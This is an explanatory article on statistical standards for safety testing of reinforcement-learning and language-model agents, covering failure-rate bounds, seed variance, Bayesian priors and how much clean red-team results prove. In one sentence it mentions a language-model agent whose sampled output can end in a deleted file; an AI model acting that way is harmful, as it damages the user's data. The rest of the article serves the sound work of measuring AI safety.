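# Statistical Reliability Standards for Safety Tests of Learning Agents

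## Agents, runs, episodes and the claims made from them

A learning agent is a computer program that acquires its behavior through trial and error instead of following rules a programmer wrote in advance. Before anyone relies on such an agent, its developers usually test it for unsafe behavior by letting it attempt a task many times and counting what goes wrong. The count depends partly on luck. A second test of the same agent may turn up more or fewer failures, and a second agent trained with the same code and settings may behave quite differently from the first. Statistical reliability standards account for that luck by specifying how many agents to train, how many attempts to watch, and what a developer may conclude from the results.

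Much of the statistical practice for testing learning agents comes from deep reinforcement learning, in which a neural network learns from rewards. In the late 2010s, researchers in that field found that many published comparisons used too few training runs. They designed their remedies mainly to compare average scores, but safety claims often concern rare bad outcomes, so some of the tools apply directly to safety tests and others need changing.

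### A robot among hazard zones

*CRAX* (Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulated task called Point Goal, which can serve as an example throughout. A small sphere has to reach a goal in a walled arena, and each time it does, a new goal appears at a random place. On the easiest of three levels, twelve circular hazard zones are scattered across the floor. The sphere can roll through them, but doing so counts against it.

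The *state* is the complete situation at one instant: the positions of the sphere, goal and hazards, and the sphere's motion. The agent receives an observation of that state, here 62 numbers that include distance and compass readings. Every 0.008 seconds of simulated time, it responds with an *action*, two numbers that drive the sphere. After each step the simulator returns a reward and a cost. The *reward* grows as the sphere gets closer to the goal and includes a bonus for reaching it. The *cost* is zero outside the hazards and rises toward the center of each one. For a hazard of radius r with its center at distance d, it is proportional to max(0, 1 − d/r).

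An *episode* is one attempt by a fixed agent, from the starting state to the end. The *policy* is the agent's rule for turning observations into actions. It often assigns probabilities to actions, so the same observation can lead to different ones. A *training run* produces one policy. It starts with a neural network whose weights (its adjustable numbers) are random. As the network acts, for 500 million steps in CRAX, training adjusts the weights to make actions with good results more likely. The *seed* is the number that starts the random-number generator. Changing only the seed gives a different training run and usually a different policy.

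The separate cost signal goes back to Safety Gym, an earlier set of simulated robot tasks from OpenAI. Ray, Achiam and Amodei, in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, considered the obvious alternative, which is to subtract a penalty from the reward whenever the robot touches a hazard. The designer then has to guess the size of the penalty before training. If it is too small, the agent learns to accept the hazards, and if it is too large, the agent may learn nothing at all. A limit on cost avoids the guess. Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Safety-Gymnasium*, write such a limit as

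J(π) = E[ Σ γᵗ cₜ ] ≤ b

where π is the policy, cₜ the cost at step t, γ a factor that can make later costs count for less, and b the limit. The expectation E averages over random starting states, random events in the environment and the policy's own random choices. It does not average over training runs, because π is already given.

Tomilin and colleagues add up each episode's cost without discounting, average the totals over 128 test episodes, and count a policy as safe if the average is below 25. They also plot a single episode from each of two algorithms. In its episode, PPO (proximal policy optimization), which ignores cost, went straight through the hazards and reached 33 goals. CRPO, which switches to reducing cost whenever its estimated cost exceeds the limit, steered around most of the hazards and still reached 31.

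A limit on average cost differs from a limit on the *failure rate*, the probability that an episode contains the unsafe event. Suppose that 120 of the 128 episodes cost nothing and the other eight cost 300 each. The average is 18.75, so the policy passes. But if the unsafe event is defined as a cost above 25, the agent failed in one episode out of sixteen. The formal requirement in CRAX is also stricter than the test, because expected cost must stay within the limit from every starting state, and an average over starting states can hide a few bad ones.

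### Where chance enters

Nagarajan, Warnell and Stone (2018), in *Deterministic Implementations for Reproducibility in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, measured the effects of several sources of randomness separately. They wrote a version of deep Q-learning, an algorithm that learns to estimate the value of each possible action, in which repeated runs produced identical networks. They then introduced one source of randomness at a time, trained five agents on the Atari game Breakout, and compared the final scores. The percentages below give the standard deviation of the five scores relative to their mean.

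- Initial weights: the random numbers from which the network starts (44%).
- Exploration: the random actions that an agent takes during training to discover what they lead to (17%).
- Data order: the random batches of past experience from which the network learns (7%).
- Hardware: graphics processors can add numbers in a varying order, which changes the rounding (12%, with every seed held fixed).
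- Environment: random events in the world. In this experiment the game repeated the agent's previous action a quarter of the time, whatever the agent had chosen (38%).
- Starting states: Safety Gym, for example, draws a new layout of goals and hazards for every episode.
- Sampled text: a language-model agent writes its output piece by piece, and for each piece the software usually draws from a set of candidates according to probabilities that the model assigns. The same request can end in a harmless answer one time and a deleted file the next.

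The percentages are rough because each group had five runs. Nagarajan and colleagues found no statistically significant difference between the effects of initial weights and exploration, and the figure for data order rises from 7% to 21% if each run's best score is used instead of its last. The environment figure looks large partly because agents in the randomized game scored much lower on average. The hardware figure is the most surprising, since rounding errors are tiny and took tens of thousands of steps to change any action. But a changed action leads to different experience, which leads to different weights, and the runs diverge further. The same program with the same seeds produced different learning curves on two machines, so a seed does not fully determine a training run.

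Initial weights, exploration and data order shape the policy during training, and their effects are fixed once training ends. Starting states, environmental randomness and sampled actions or text can differ from one episode to the next, which is why testers run an agent more than once. If none of them varies, more episodes add no information. In unmodified Breakout, an agent that always takes its highest-rated action plays the same game 100 times, so Nagarajan and colleagues began each of their 100 test episodes from a different position.

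### Three claims that a test report can blur

A developer who has tested the hazard-zone robot might write "this trained agent enters a hazard in at most 1% of episodes", "this training method yields safe agents", or "agent A is safer than agent B". The developer could cite the same data for all three claims, but each requires a different sample.

| Claim | Held fixed | What must vary in the sample | One independent observation |
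|---|---|---|---|
| This trained agent fails at most this often | The policy | Starting states, environment, sampled actions or text | An episode |
| This training method yields safe agents | The algorithm and its settings | All of those, plus initial weights, exploration, data order and hardware effects | A training run |
| Agent A is safer than agent B (two finished policies) | Both policies | Starting states, environment, sampled actions or text | An episode of each |
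| Method A is safer than method B | Both algorithms and their settings | Everything that varies between and within training runs | A training run of each |

A claim about one trained agent requires test episodes that resemble those the agent will meet in use, including in how it picks its actions. A test in which the agent always takes its top-rated action does not cover a deployment in which it samples its actions. Random variation in training does not affect such a claim, because the agent's policy is already fixed.

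A single policy's scores can vary a great deal from game to game. In *Let's Play Again*, Clary, Foley and colleagues (2019) trained agents on five Atari games, with ten seeds for each combination of game and algorithm, and recorded 100 games from every agent. In some cases all ten agents had much the same spread of scores, so the apparent differences between seeds were really variation within each agent. On Q\*bert, the scores of agents trained with the a2c algorithm fell into two clusters. The overall mean, about 2,425, lay between the clusters and was among the agents' least common scores. An average would be equally uninformative for a robot that is very safe in some hazard layouts and very unsafe in others.

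A claim about a training method matters whenever the developer will train again, for a software update or a new site, because each new run resamples every source of randomness. A thousand episodes of one agent therefore amount to one observation of the method. Ten runs of 128 episodes each give 1,280 episodes but only ten independent policies. Episodes that share a policy tend to resemble one another, so the analysis cannot treat all 1,280 as independent.

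Selecting the best result makes it even less clear whether a claim is about one agent or the method that produced it. *Reproducibility of Benchmarked Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks for Continuous Control* (2017) notes that several well-known code collections included routines that search for the best random seed. A developer may train ten robots and keep the one with the highest score, but that score is partly luck and will tend to overstate the robot's performance. Clary and colleagues recommend, among other corrections, testing the chosen agent again on fresh episodes. This can support a claim about that agent, but a claim about the method would require repeating the whole procedure, including the selection. Choosing settings such as the learning rate raises the same problem, and *Hyperparameters in Reinforcement Learning and How To Tune Them* (2023) advises choosing them on one set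 of seeds and reporting results on another.

Both difficulties also apply to comparisons between methods. "CRPO is safer than PPO" is a claim about two methods, so one plotted episode of each can illustrate it but cannot support it. Similarly, the developer of a large language model often has only one finished training run to examine. Thousands of test conversations may show precisely how often that model misbehaves, but they still provide only one sample of what the training method produces.

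All of these claims concern agents that have finished training, and they don't cover safety during training. Tomilin and colleagues tracked four cost-limiting methods on a CRAX task that limits a humanoid robot's speed. All four satisfied the limit at the end of training, but three had exceeded it earlier.

### What a confidence interval promises

Test reports often attach a 95% confidence interval to an average. For n independent observations with mean m and standard deviation s, the usual interval runs from m − t·s/√n to m + t·s/√n, where t is a tabulated factor that depends on n (2.26 for ten observations). Suppose ten training runs of the robot give average episode costs of 11, 12, 13, 14, 15, 16, 17, 18, 19 and 35. The mean is 17 and the interval runs from about 12.1 to 21.9.

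If researchers repeated the whole experiment many times, with ten new training runs each time, and calculated a 95% confidence interval by the same formula, about 95% of those intervals would contain the true mean. The formula alone does not justify saying that the true mean has a 95% probability of lying between 12.1 and 21.9, because that claim also requires an assumption about which values were plausible before the experiment.

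The interval describes the mean across training runs, not individual agents. In the example, it lies entirely below the limit of 25, yet one agent in ten has an average cost of 35. More training runs would narrow the interval without making that agent safer. The interval also accounts only for the sources of chance that varied in the sample. One calculated from episodes of a single policy therefore does not extend to the next training run, and no interval extends to conditions that the test left out.

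An interval's 95% coverage also depends on assumptions that may not hold in small samples. On two CRAX tasks, the first three training runs happened to give similar results, so their interval was narrower than the one from all twenty runs, and nothing in it showed that three runs were too few.

### Ten runs of the same algorithm

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* (2017, published at AAAI in 2018), Henderson, Islam and colleagues showed that differences between seeds can be mistaken for differences between algorithms. They trained a simulated running robot called HalfCheetah ten times with one algorithm, TRPO (trust region policy optimization), changing only the seed. They then split the runs into two groups of five and averaged each group. The two learning curves look as if they came from different algorithms. A t-test, the standard check for a difference between two means, gave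 t = −9.09 and p = 0.0016. The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large when there is no real difference, as was the case here because only the seeds differed.

Ten runs can be split into two groups of five in 126 ways, so one split cannot show how often two groups from the same algorithm will appear to differ. In *How Many Random Seeds?*, Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer (2018) estimated this frequency from 42 runs of a single algorithm. They repeatedly drew two random groups and counted how often a test wrongly found a difference. With five runs in each group, a t-test set to a 5% error rate was wrong slightly more than 5% of the time. A method based on bootstrap intervals, which are calculated by resampling the data, was wrong about 10% of the time. Most comparisons of an algorithm with itself therefore correctly find no difference, but a field that publishes many comparisons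 of this size will accumulate false discoveries, and will do so faster if authors choose which runs to show.

Henderson and colleagues pointed out that some researchers had reported only their best few runs. Colas and colleagues observed that every paper Henderson's team reviewed, as well as the team's own, had used five seeds or fewer. Henderson and colleagues asked researchers to run many seeds, report confidence intervals and significance tests, and publish all settings and code. They declined to name a number of runs and instead suggested power analysis, which calculates how many are enough to detect a given difference. Colas and colleagues worked out that method in detail the next year. Authors then had to justify how many seeds they used. Tomilin and colleagues, for instance, measured how their confidence intervals narrowed as they added runs before settling on ten seeds for most of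 their experiments.

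## How many episodes bound the failure rate of one trained agent

Suppose a developer has finished training the hazard-zone robot and wants to state that it fails in at most 1% of episodes, where a failure is an episode with a cost above 25. The developer freezes the policy, runs n episodes and counts the failures. The count is easy to interpret if the episodes are independent, with nothing carried over from one to the next, and typical of those the robot will meet in use. Each episode then has the same unknown probability p of failure, which is the failure rate.

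### A run of clean episodes

If an agent fails each episode independently with probability p, it completes n episodes without a failure with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. An agent that fails 1% of the time gets through 100 episodes without a failure in 37% of tests, and through 299 episodes in just under 5%.

Now suppose that all n episodes were clean. The upper confidence bound u is the failure rate at which such a result would have had probability α, the risk of error that the tester accepts (5% for 95% confidence):

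(1 − u)ⁿ = α, and therefore u = 1 − α^(1/n)

If the true failure rate is higher than u, the probability of a clean result is below α. A tester who reports u after every clean test will therefore report a bound that is too low in at most a fraction α of tests, whatever the true rate is. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* derives the same formula for small clinical studies, which often end with no adverse events. The CRAX researchers ran 128 test episodes per policy, so a clean result would give a bound of 2.3%.

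Taking logarithms gives n·ln(1 − u) = ln α. For small u, ln(1 − u) is close to −u, and ln 0.05 is −2.996, so the 95% bound is close to 3/n. Hanley and Lippman-Hand popularized this *rule of three* among doctors in 1983, and *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* later recommended it to surgeons reporting series of operations without a death. Smith, Winkler and Fryback (2000), in *The First Positive*, note that above 30 trials the rule matches the exact bound to the nearest percentage point. With fewer trials, the rule's bound is too high. For ten trials without a failure, it gives 30%, while the exact bound is 25.9%. Browne, in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems Comments and Replies*, proposed 3/(n + 1.7), which gives 25.6%. At 99% confidence, the numerator in the rule of three is 4.6 instead of 3.

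Solving the equation for n gives the number of clean episodes needed to support a claim, n = ln α / ln(1 − p), rounded up.

| Claimed limit on the failure rate | Clean episodes at 95% confidence | Clean episodes at 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 44 |
| 5% | 59 | 90 |
| 1% | 299 | 459 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,603 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | 46,050 |

Raising confidence from 95% to 99% takes about 50% more episodes, while lowering the limit on the failure rate tenfold takes ten times as many. *R-BED* (2026), a framework for evaluating AI systems, lists the number of episodes needed at 95% confidence for limits of 10%, 1% and 0.1%, subject to the two conditions above. *ANI-Gamut* (2026), a benchmark for agents that act through network interfaces, uses the rule of three to plan a few hundred runs for every combination of test conditions, so that it can claim damage occurs in under 1% of runs.

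The bound also depends on what the tester counts as a trial. *Refuse, Decompose, Refresh* (2026), a protocol for checking automated evaluators, reports no false detections among 20 physical components. This gives a 95% upper limit of 13.9% on the false detection rate, which passes because it is below the 20% tolerance set in advance. Splitting the same components by operating regime yields 54 units and a limit of 5.4%, but that figure is only descriptive under the protocol. Dividing the same evidence into more units lowers the bound, so the tester has to choose the unit before the test and have a reason to regard the units as independent.

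### When some episodes fail

The reasoning extends to a test with k failures. The bound is now the failure rate at which k *or fewer* failures would have had probability α:

Σ C(n, i) uⁱ (1 − u)ⁿ⁻ⁱ = α, summing over i from 0 to k

Here C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose which i of the n episodes fail. When k = 0, the sum has one term and the formula reduces to the earlier one. For other values of k, a computer solves for the one-sided Clopper–Pearson bound, usually as the 1 − α quantile of a beta distribution with parameters k + 1 and n − k. Statisticians call this bound exact because it comes from the binomial distribution itself instead of an approximation. *The use of confidence or fiducial limits* (Clopper and Pearson, 1934) includes charts for reading off the limits and planning sample sizes.

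If one of the 299 episodes fails, the upper bound rises from 1.0% to 1.6%, and the developer can no longer claim a failure rate of at most 1%. The next table gives the number of episodes needed to support each claim at 95% confidence, depending on how many failures the test allows.

| Failures allowed | 5% limit | 1% limit | 0.1% limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59 | 299 | 2,995 |
| 1 | 93 | 473 | 4,742 |
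| 2 | 124 | 628 | 6,294 |
| 5 | 208 | 1,049 | 10,511 |
| 10 | 336 | 1,693 | 16,959 |

The first failure raises the number of episodes required by nearly 60%. With many failures, the number depends on how close the observed failure rate is to the limit. *CORE-RL* (GS, Ravi and colleagues, 2026) applies this bound to control agents and calculates that a 5% limit at 90% confidence requires 45 episodes with no failures and 2,275 with 100 failures, an observed rate of 4.4%.

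A zero-failure test needs the fewest episodes to support a claim, but it rejects many good agents. A robot with a true failure rate of 0.1%, a tenth of the 1% limit, has about a 26% chance of failing at least once in 299 episodes and being rejected. If the developer instead plans 1,049 episodes and allows up to five failures, the same robot passes more than 99.9% of the time. A robot with a 0.5% failure rate passes the short test 22% of the time and the long one 57% of the time. Both tests have at most a 5% chance of passing a robot that fails more than 1% of the time. The developer has to choose a row of the table before testing, because running extra episodes after a failure changes the error rate.

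### Why the usual interval fails near zero

Many test reports use a different formula, based on the normal distribution. With p̂ = k/n as the observed failure rate, the 95% interval is

p̂ ± 1.96 √( p̂(1 − p̂)/n )

When no episode fails, p̂ and the square root are both zero, so the interval runs from 0 to 0. It would therefore indicate perfect safety with the same certainty after ten episodes as after ten million. This happens because the formula estimates variability from the sample, and identical outcomes have none. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, show this collapse to zero width on a 20-question test of language models that use tools.

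The problem remains when a test produces a few failures. Brown, Cai and DasGupta (2001), in *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion*, calculated how often the nominal 95% interval contains a true rate of 0.5%. The interval contains that rate 94.5% of the time with 591 trials, but only 79.2% of the time with 592. The drop comes from samples with exactly one failure, about 15% of the total, because their interval extends just past 0.5% at 591 trials and stops just short of it at 592. A tester who does not know the true rate cannot tell whether a given number of trials falls before or after such a drop.

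Statisticians agree that this interval should not be used for small counts, but they disagree about what should replace it. Brown and colleagues call the exact Clopper–Pearson interval "wastefully conservative" because it is wider than it needs to be and usually contains the true value more often than its stated level. Like Bowyer and colleagues, they favor the Wilson interval, an improved normal approximation whose coverage is close to 95% on average but sometimes falls below it. *The cost of using exact confidence intervals for a binomial proportion* (2013) points out the exact interval's advantage, that its coverage never drops below the stated level.

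The difference is modest when a test produces no failures. A one-sided Wilson bound would support a 1% limit after 268 failure-free episodes instead of 299. But an agent with a failure rate just over 1% has a 6.8% chance of completing 268 episodes without a failure, which exceeds the nominal 5% risk. Average coverage is a sensible aim for a researcher who estimates many rates, but a developer who promises a particular limit on failures has better reason to run the extra 31 episodes.

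Software often returns a two-sided interval, which splits the 5% risk between the two ends. After a test with no failures, the upper end of that interval is 1 − 0.025^(1/n), or about 3.7/n, so a report should state whether its interval is one-sided or two-sided.

### Bayesian bounds

A Bayesian calculation gives the probability that the robot's failure rate is below 1%, which none of these methods does. It needs a *prior*, a probability distribution for p representing the tester's beliefs before the test. The usual choice is a beta distribution, Beta(a, b), which has mean a/(a + b) and carries roughly the information of a failures in a + b earlier episodes. After k failures in n new episodes, it becomes Beta(a + k, b + n − k), the *posterior*. The 95% credible bound is the value that p lies below with 95% posterior probability.

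Under the uniform prior, Beta(1, 1), every failure rate from 0 to 100% is equally plausible. After n clean episodes, this prior gives an upper bound of 1 − α^(1/(n+1)), the same as the exact confidence bound after n + 1 clean episodes. For 299 clean episodes, the bound is 0.99% with the uniform prior and 1.00% with the exact confidence method, so the prior barely changes the result.

The agreement does not hold for other priors. The Jeffreys prior, Beta(½, ½), is also a standard way of expressing ignorance, but it puts more weight on rates near 0 and 100%. It gives a bound of 0.64% after 299 clean episodes, and about 190 are enough for a 1% limit. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) shows that a prior based on actual knowledge can lower the bound much further. In its example, taken from Hanley and Lippman-Hand, 167 patients receive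 a new contrast agent for X-ray imaging and none has a serious reaction. The rule of three gives a bound of 1.8%. The older agent caused reactions in 0.15% of patients, so the paper uses a prior with that mean and a 95% probability that the new rate is below 0.75%. This prior lowers the bound to 0.11% with no additional patients.

Winkler and colleagues see this as a reason to think carefully about the prior. A uniform prior gives a 50% chance that more than half of all patients will react, which no radiologist would believe. They also argue that a cautious bound can mislead when it is used in another calculation. In their case, a newborn tested positive for a rare metabolic disorder after a screening program had produced about 13,000 correct negatives and no false positives. The child's chance of having the disorder came out at 1.8% when the rule-of-three bound was used as the false-positive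 rate, but 5.3% when the mean of a posterior based on expert opinion was used instead. A developer could make the same mistake with a monitor that watches an agent for unsafe behavior, because an inflated false-alarm rate makes a real alarm easier to dismiss. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* adds that multiplying several such bounds together compounds the pessimism.

The case for the confidence bound is that it limits how often the procedure errs at each possible true failure rate. Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026) point out in *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* that a credible bound lacks this guarantee. If the robot fails more often than its developer believed, a confident prior will repeatedly produce bounds that are too low, and the developer who chooses the prior often wants to release the robot. An outside reviewer who doubts the prior has no reason to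 accept the result.

The exact bound suits a claim addressed to people with different prior beliefs, while a posterior suits a decision that needs a best estimate or combines several uncertain quantities, provided the developer publishes both the prior and the bound that a uniform prior would have given.

### How much a clean result should change a belief

A clean test always yields a bound, but the bound may be too loose to matter. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, measured the value of a clean result by how well it separates two hypotheses about a language model. On the riskier hypothesis the model produces harmful output at rate p, and on the safer one at rate rp. Kaur mostly takes r = 0.5, since developers often claim to have halved a risk. The *likelihood ratio* of a clean result is its probability on the riskier hypothesis divided by its probability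 on the safer one:

Λ₀ = [ (1 − p) / (1 − rp) ]ⁿ

Multiplying the prior odds of the riskier hypothesis by Λ₀ gives the new odds. AdvBench, a public set of harmful requests, has 520 prompts. If the two hypothesized failure rates are 1% and 0.5%, a run with no failures gives Λ₀ = 0.073, and someone who started at even odds should now give the riskier hypothesis a probability of about 7%. If the rates are 0.1% and 0.05%, Λ₀ is 0.77 and that probability should fall only from 50% to 44%. Cutting the odds by a factor of ten takes 458 prompts without a failure in the first case and 4,602 in the second.

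Kaur also tabulated the chance (1 − p)ⁿ that a model with harm rate p causes no harm in n test episodes, which the paper calls the false-certification probability.

| True harm rate | 250 prompts | 520 prompts | 2,100 prompts | 10,000 prompts | 100,000 prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 8.1% | 0.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.1% | 77.9% | 59.4% | 12.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.01% | 97.5% | 94.9% | 81.1% | 36.8% | 0.0% |
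| 0.001% | 99.8% | 99.5% | 97.9% | 90.5% | 36.8% |

The largest of the eight public test suites in the paper has 2,100 items. Passing every item is strong evidence against a harm rate of 1% but almost no evidence against a rate of 0.01%. These assessments are based on how often a model with a known harm rate would pass. The probability that a model that has passed is unsafe also depends on the prior odds.

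A single harmful output in n prompts has a likelihood ratio too, Λ₁ = (1/r) [(1 − p)/(1 − rp)]ⁿ⁻¹. On a logarithmic scale, a clean sheet shifts the odds toward safety by about np(1 − r), and one failure shifts them toward danger by about ln(1/r) − np(1 − r). The two shifts are equal in size when

p = ln(1/r) / (2n(1 − r))

For 520 prompts and r = 0.5, this crossing rate is 0.13%. When p is below this rate, observing one failure is stronger evidence than observing none. At p = 0.1%, observing one failure multiplies the odds by 1.54 and observing none multiplies them by 0.77, so one failure provides 1.7 times as much evidence on the logarithmic scale. At p = 0.001%, it provides 266 times as much.

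Above the crossing rate, a clean sheet is stronger evidence than one failure, and Kaur cites this against critics who dismiss safety benchmarks altogether. The paper's example is a harm rate p of 1%, where a clean sheet has 1.4 times the weight of one failure. But at that rate the riskier model would average about five harmful outputs in 520 prompts, so a single failure also favors the safer hypothesis. One failure is evidence of danger only when p is below twice the crossing rate, here 0.27%, so a clean sheet outweighs an incriminating failure only when p is between 0.13% and 0.27%. A reproducible failure also shows that the model is capable of the harmful act, and no number of clean trials can show that it is not.

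The harm rate in these formulas depends on both the model and the testing procedure. Suppose a skilled team, free to adapt its questions, would draw out harmful behavior from 90% of risky models and 10% of acceptable ones. One unsuccessful campaign by that team has Λ₀ = 0.1/0.9, or 0.11. Reaching the same ratio with fixed prompts would take about 4,400 prompts without a harmful response, if each prompt had a 0.1% chance of eliciting harm from a risky model and a 0.05% chance from an acceptable one. The whole campaign counts as one trial, however many questions it contains, because each question depends on the earlier answers. The calculation requires both percentages, because a failed campaign would provide no evidence if the team succeeded equally often against risky and acceptable models. Kaur chose these rates for illustration. To measure the team's success rate against risky models, a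 developer needs a model known to be capable of the harm.

### From test episodes to deployment

A failure rate of 1% can still mean many failures once an agent is deployed. Suppose the hazard-zone robot passes 299 clean episodes and its owner plans a million episodes a year. The 95% upper bound on its failure rate is 1%, which allows up to 10,000 expected failures a year. The posterior mean with a uniform prior is 1/(n + 2), or about 3,300 failures a year, and with the Jeffreys prior it gives about 1,700. The observed rate of zero would predict none. All four figures come from the same 299 episodes, and the test results alone are not enough to choose among them.

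The owner can also work backward from the harm that would be tolerable. If N is the number of planned episodes and H the expected number of failures that the owner will accept, the failure rate must be at most H/N. By the rule of three the test then needs about

n ≈ 3N/H

clean episodes. Suppose the owner can bear $20,000 of damage a year. If each failure scratches the robot and costs $200, H is 100 and the test takes 29,956 clean episodes. If each failure destroys a $20,000 robot, H is 1 and the test takes about three million, three times as many as the robot will run in the year. Whenever the owner can accept fewer than three expected failures, the clean test has to be longer than the deployment it is meant to protect.

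Iwasaki and Yoshida (2005) apply the same limit to future patients. They note that after n patients without an adverse event, three events among the next n would be quite possible. If the true rate equals the bound, the next n episodes will contain three failures on average and at least one with 95% probability. Under a uniform prior on the failure rate, the chance of at least one failure is almost exactly one half. A month of testing without a failure is therefore weak grounds for expecting none in a month of use.

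A regulator can also account for the tolerated harm through the odds that a model is unsafe. In Kaur's version, the regulator compares the harm of releasing an unsafe model with the harm of a needless delay. If the first is 100 times the second and the regulator starts from even odds, the clean result must cut the odds by a factor of 100. That takes 915 trials when the higher failure rate is 1%, 9,204 at 0.1% and 92,097 at 0.01%. These numbers are about three times those in the 95% table, partly because the regulator requires stronger evidence and partly because the test must distinguish a rate from half that rate.

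Multiplying a rate by the number of episodes works when each episode is a separate chance of harm, but it can fail when progress carries over from one attempt to the next. Phuong and colleagues (2024) tested whether Google's Gemini 1.0 models could complete dangerous multi-step tasks, so success was the unsafe event. For one task, they started each model ten times from a prepared state at each of four milestones. Every attempt failed, and they reported a Bayesian bound of less than one in 2,700 on the chance of completing the whole task.

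Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues asked how many attempts in deployment that record could cover if the probability of ever completing the task must stay below 1%, at 97.5% confidence. They counted each try at a single milestone as one attempt. The record covers 185 attempts if every failure sends the model back to the beginning, but only ten if the model keeps each milestone it has reached. Both figures assume that a model in deployment is never more likely to pass a milestone than it was from the prepared state, which the forty clean attempts do not test.

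## How much safety differs between training runs

After 299 episodes without a failure, a developer can claim that the tested robot fails in at most 1% of episodes. If the developer trains again with a new seed, the new robot has its own failure rate, which those episodes did not measure. *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (2023), a guide to running experiments, compares an algorithm with fixed settings to a subspecies of laboratory rat, and each agent it produces to one animal. A psychologist could learn a great deal about a single rat by sending it through a maze a thousand times, but would need more rats to find out how much the subspecies varies.

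### More episodes or more agents

Tetteh and Fleming (2026), in *Vision–Language Signals in Constrained RL*, trained agents to drive a simulated car. One of their algorithms was PPO-Lagrangian, a version of PPO that adjusts a penalty during training to keep the average cost near a limit, here 25. In medium traffic, they trained five agents with it and tested each in 50 episodes, counting an episode as a catastrophe if its cost exceeded 100. Four of the agents had a catastrophe in 26% to 36% of their episodes, while the fifth had one in only 6% (three episodes).

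Suppose a developer had trained only the fifth agent. Its three failures in 50 episodes give a valid exact 95% upper bound of 14.8% on that agent's failure rate. Testing it for another 5,000 episodes would tighten the bound but would not show how often the other four agents fail.

The reason is that the observed failure rate has two sources of variation. Let μ be the average failure rate of all the agents that a training method could produce, and τ² the variance of their individual rates p. If a tester trains k agents and runs m episodes of each, the overall failure rate in the test has variance

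τ²/k + E[ p(1 − p) ] / (km)

Running more episodes per agent increases m, which shrinks only the second term. The first term shrinks only when the tester trains more agents. With a single agent, the first term equals τ², which the tester can't estimate from the data because estimating a spread takes at least two values.

### A bound on the share of unsafe agents

The zero-failure bound also applies when each trial is a training run. An agent counts as unsafe if its failure rate exceeds a limit chosen in advance, such as 1%, and q is the share of unsafe agents among all those the training method could produce. If k independent runs all yield safe agents, the 95% upper bound on q is 1 − 0.05^(1/k).

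| Training runs, all safe | Upper bound on the share of unsafe agents |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 2 | 78% |
| 3 | 63% |
| 5 | 45% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 29 | 10% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |

If one agent is safe, the training method could still produce unsafe agents 95% of the time, no matter how long the developer tests that agent. Even if ten agents are all safe, about one in four future agents could be unsafe.

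Running more episodes per agent doesn't remove the uncertainty that comes from training only a few agents. *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) evaluates each method with ten training seeds and 1,000 test episodes per agent, or 10,000 episodes per method. If all 10,000 were independent and free of failures, the bound on the failure rate would be 0.03%. But a method in which 26% of agents fail in every episode and the rest never fail would still produce ten perfect agents in a row about 5% of the time. With ten agents and no assumption about how agents differ, no number of episodes can therefore bring the bound on the next agent's chance of failure below 26%. This is an extreme case, and a tester who can justify assuming that agents differ less will get a lower bound. The paper also reports the lowest safety rate of any seed, which would reveal a single bad agent that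 the pooled rate could hide.

The table assumes that the tester classifies every agent correctly, but classifying an agent also takes episodes. Suppose each of ten agents must complete 299 episodes without a failure. An agent with a failure rate above 1% passes less than 5% of the time, so a random training run passes with a probability of at most 1 − 0.95q. Setting (1 − 0.95q)¹⁰ equal to 0.05 gives an upper bound on q of 27%, slightly above the 26% for perfect classification. If the tester runs only 50 episodes per agent, an agent just over the 1% limit passes about 60% of the time, and the bound rises to 66%.

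Unsafe agents in the sample raise the bound, just as failed episodes do. In the earlier example, one of the ten robots had an average cost of 35, above the limit of 25. Counting it as unsafe gives a bound of 39%.

Dropping bad runs invalidates the calculation. If a developer trains twelve agents, discards two that "failed to learn" and reports ten safe ones, the table gives 26%. Counting the discarded two as unsafe raises the figure to 44%. *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* notes that animal researchers commonly exclude animals that perform badly, but warns that reinforcement learning lacks the prior knowledge that would easily justify doing so. Some exclusions are legitimate. One of Tetteh and Fleming's runs had saved only its untrained starting network, and including it raised a group's catastrophe rate from 6.0% to 20.7%. They left it out and published both figures. Developers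 can avoid the suspicion that they excluded runs for being unsafe by writing the exclusion rule before seeing any results.

The formula also works without a definition of "unsafe". At 95% confidence, at most 26% of future agents will do worse than the worst of ten tested agents. For the robots above, at most 26% will have an average cost above 35. Statisticians call this a *tolerance bound* because it covers a stated share of individual agents. As the tester adds runs, the bound settles at a fixed value rather than at the mean, because individual agents still differ.

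### Twenty seeds on eight control tasks

How much agents differ depends on the task. Tomilin and colleagues measured this on the easiest level of all eight CRAX tasks. They trained eight algorithms with 20 seeds on each task, for a total of 1,280 runs. They expressed half the width of the 95% confidence interval for the mean final score as a percentage of that mean, then averaged these percentages over the algorithms and over reward and cost.

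With two seeds, the half-width of the confidence interval was about 90% of the mean. It fell to 40% with three seeds and 22% with five, and narrowed slowly with more than five. On Spider Lift, where a six-legged robot must walk without putting certain feet on the ground, the half-width was 382% of the mean with two seeds.

Some of this early improvement would occur on any task, because an interval based on the t-distribution is wider when there are few observations from which to estimate the spread. For the same standard deviation s, its half-width is 9.0s with two observations, 2.5s with three, 1.2s with five and 0.7s with ten. The curve is therefore steep at first mainly because two or three runs are too few to estimate a spread, and its later flattening does not show that the agents have become alike.

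With ten seeds, the half-width was about 5% on Point Goal and Point Circle but about 30% on Point Push, Spider Lift and Walker Pathway. By the t formula, 30% corresponds to a standard deviation of about 42% of the mean. If a method's cost varied that much around a mean of 20 and was normally distributed, its average would meet the limit of 25, but more than a quarter of its agents would exceed it. The CRAX percentages mix reward with cost, so this is an illustration and not a measured rate of unsafe agents.

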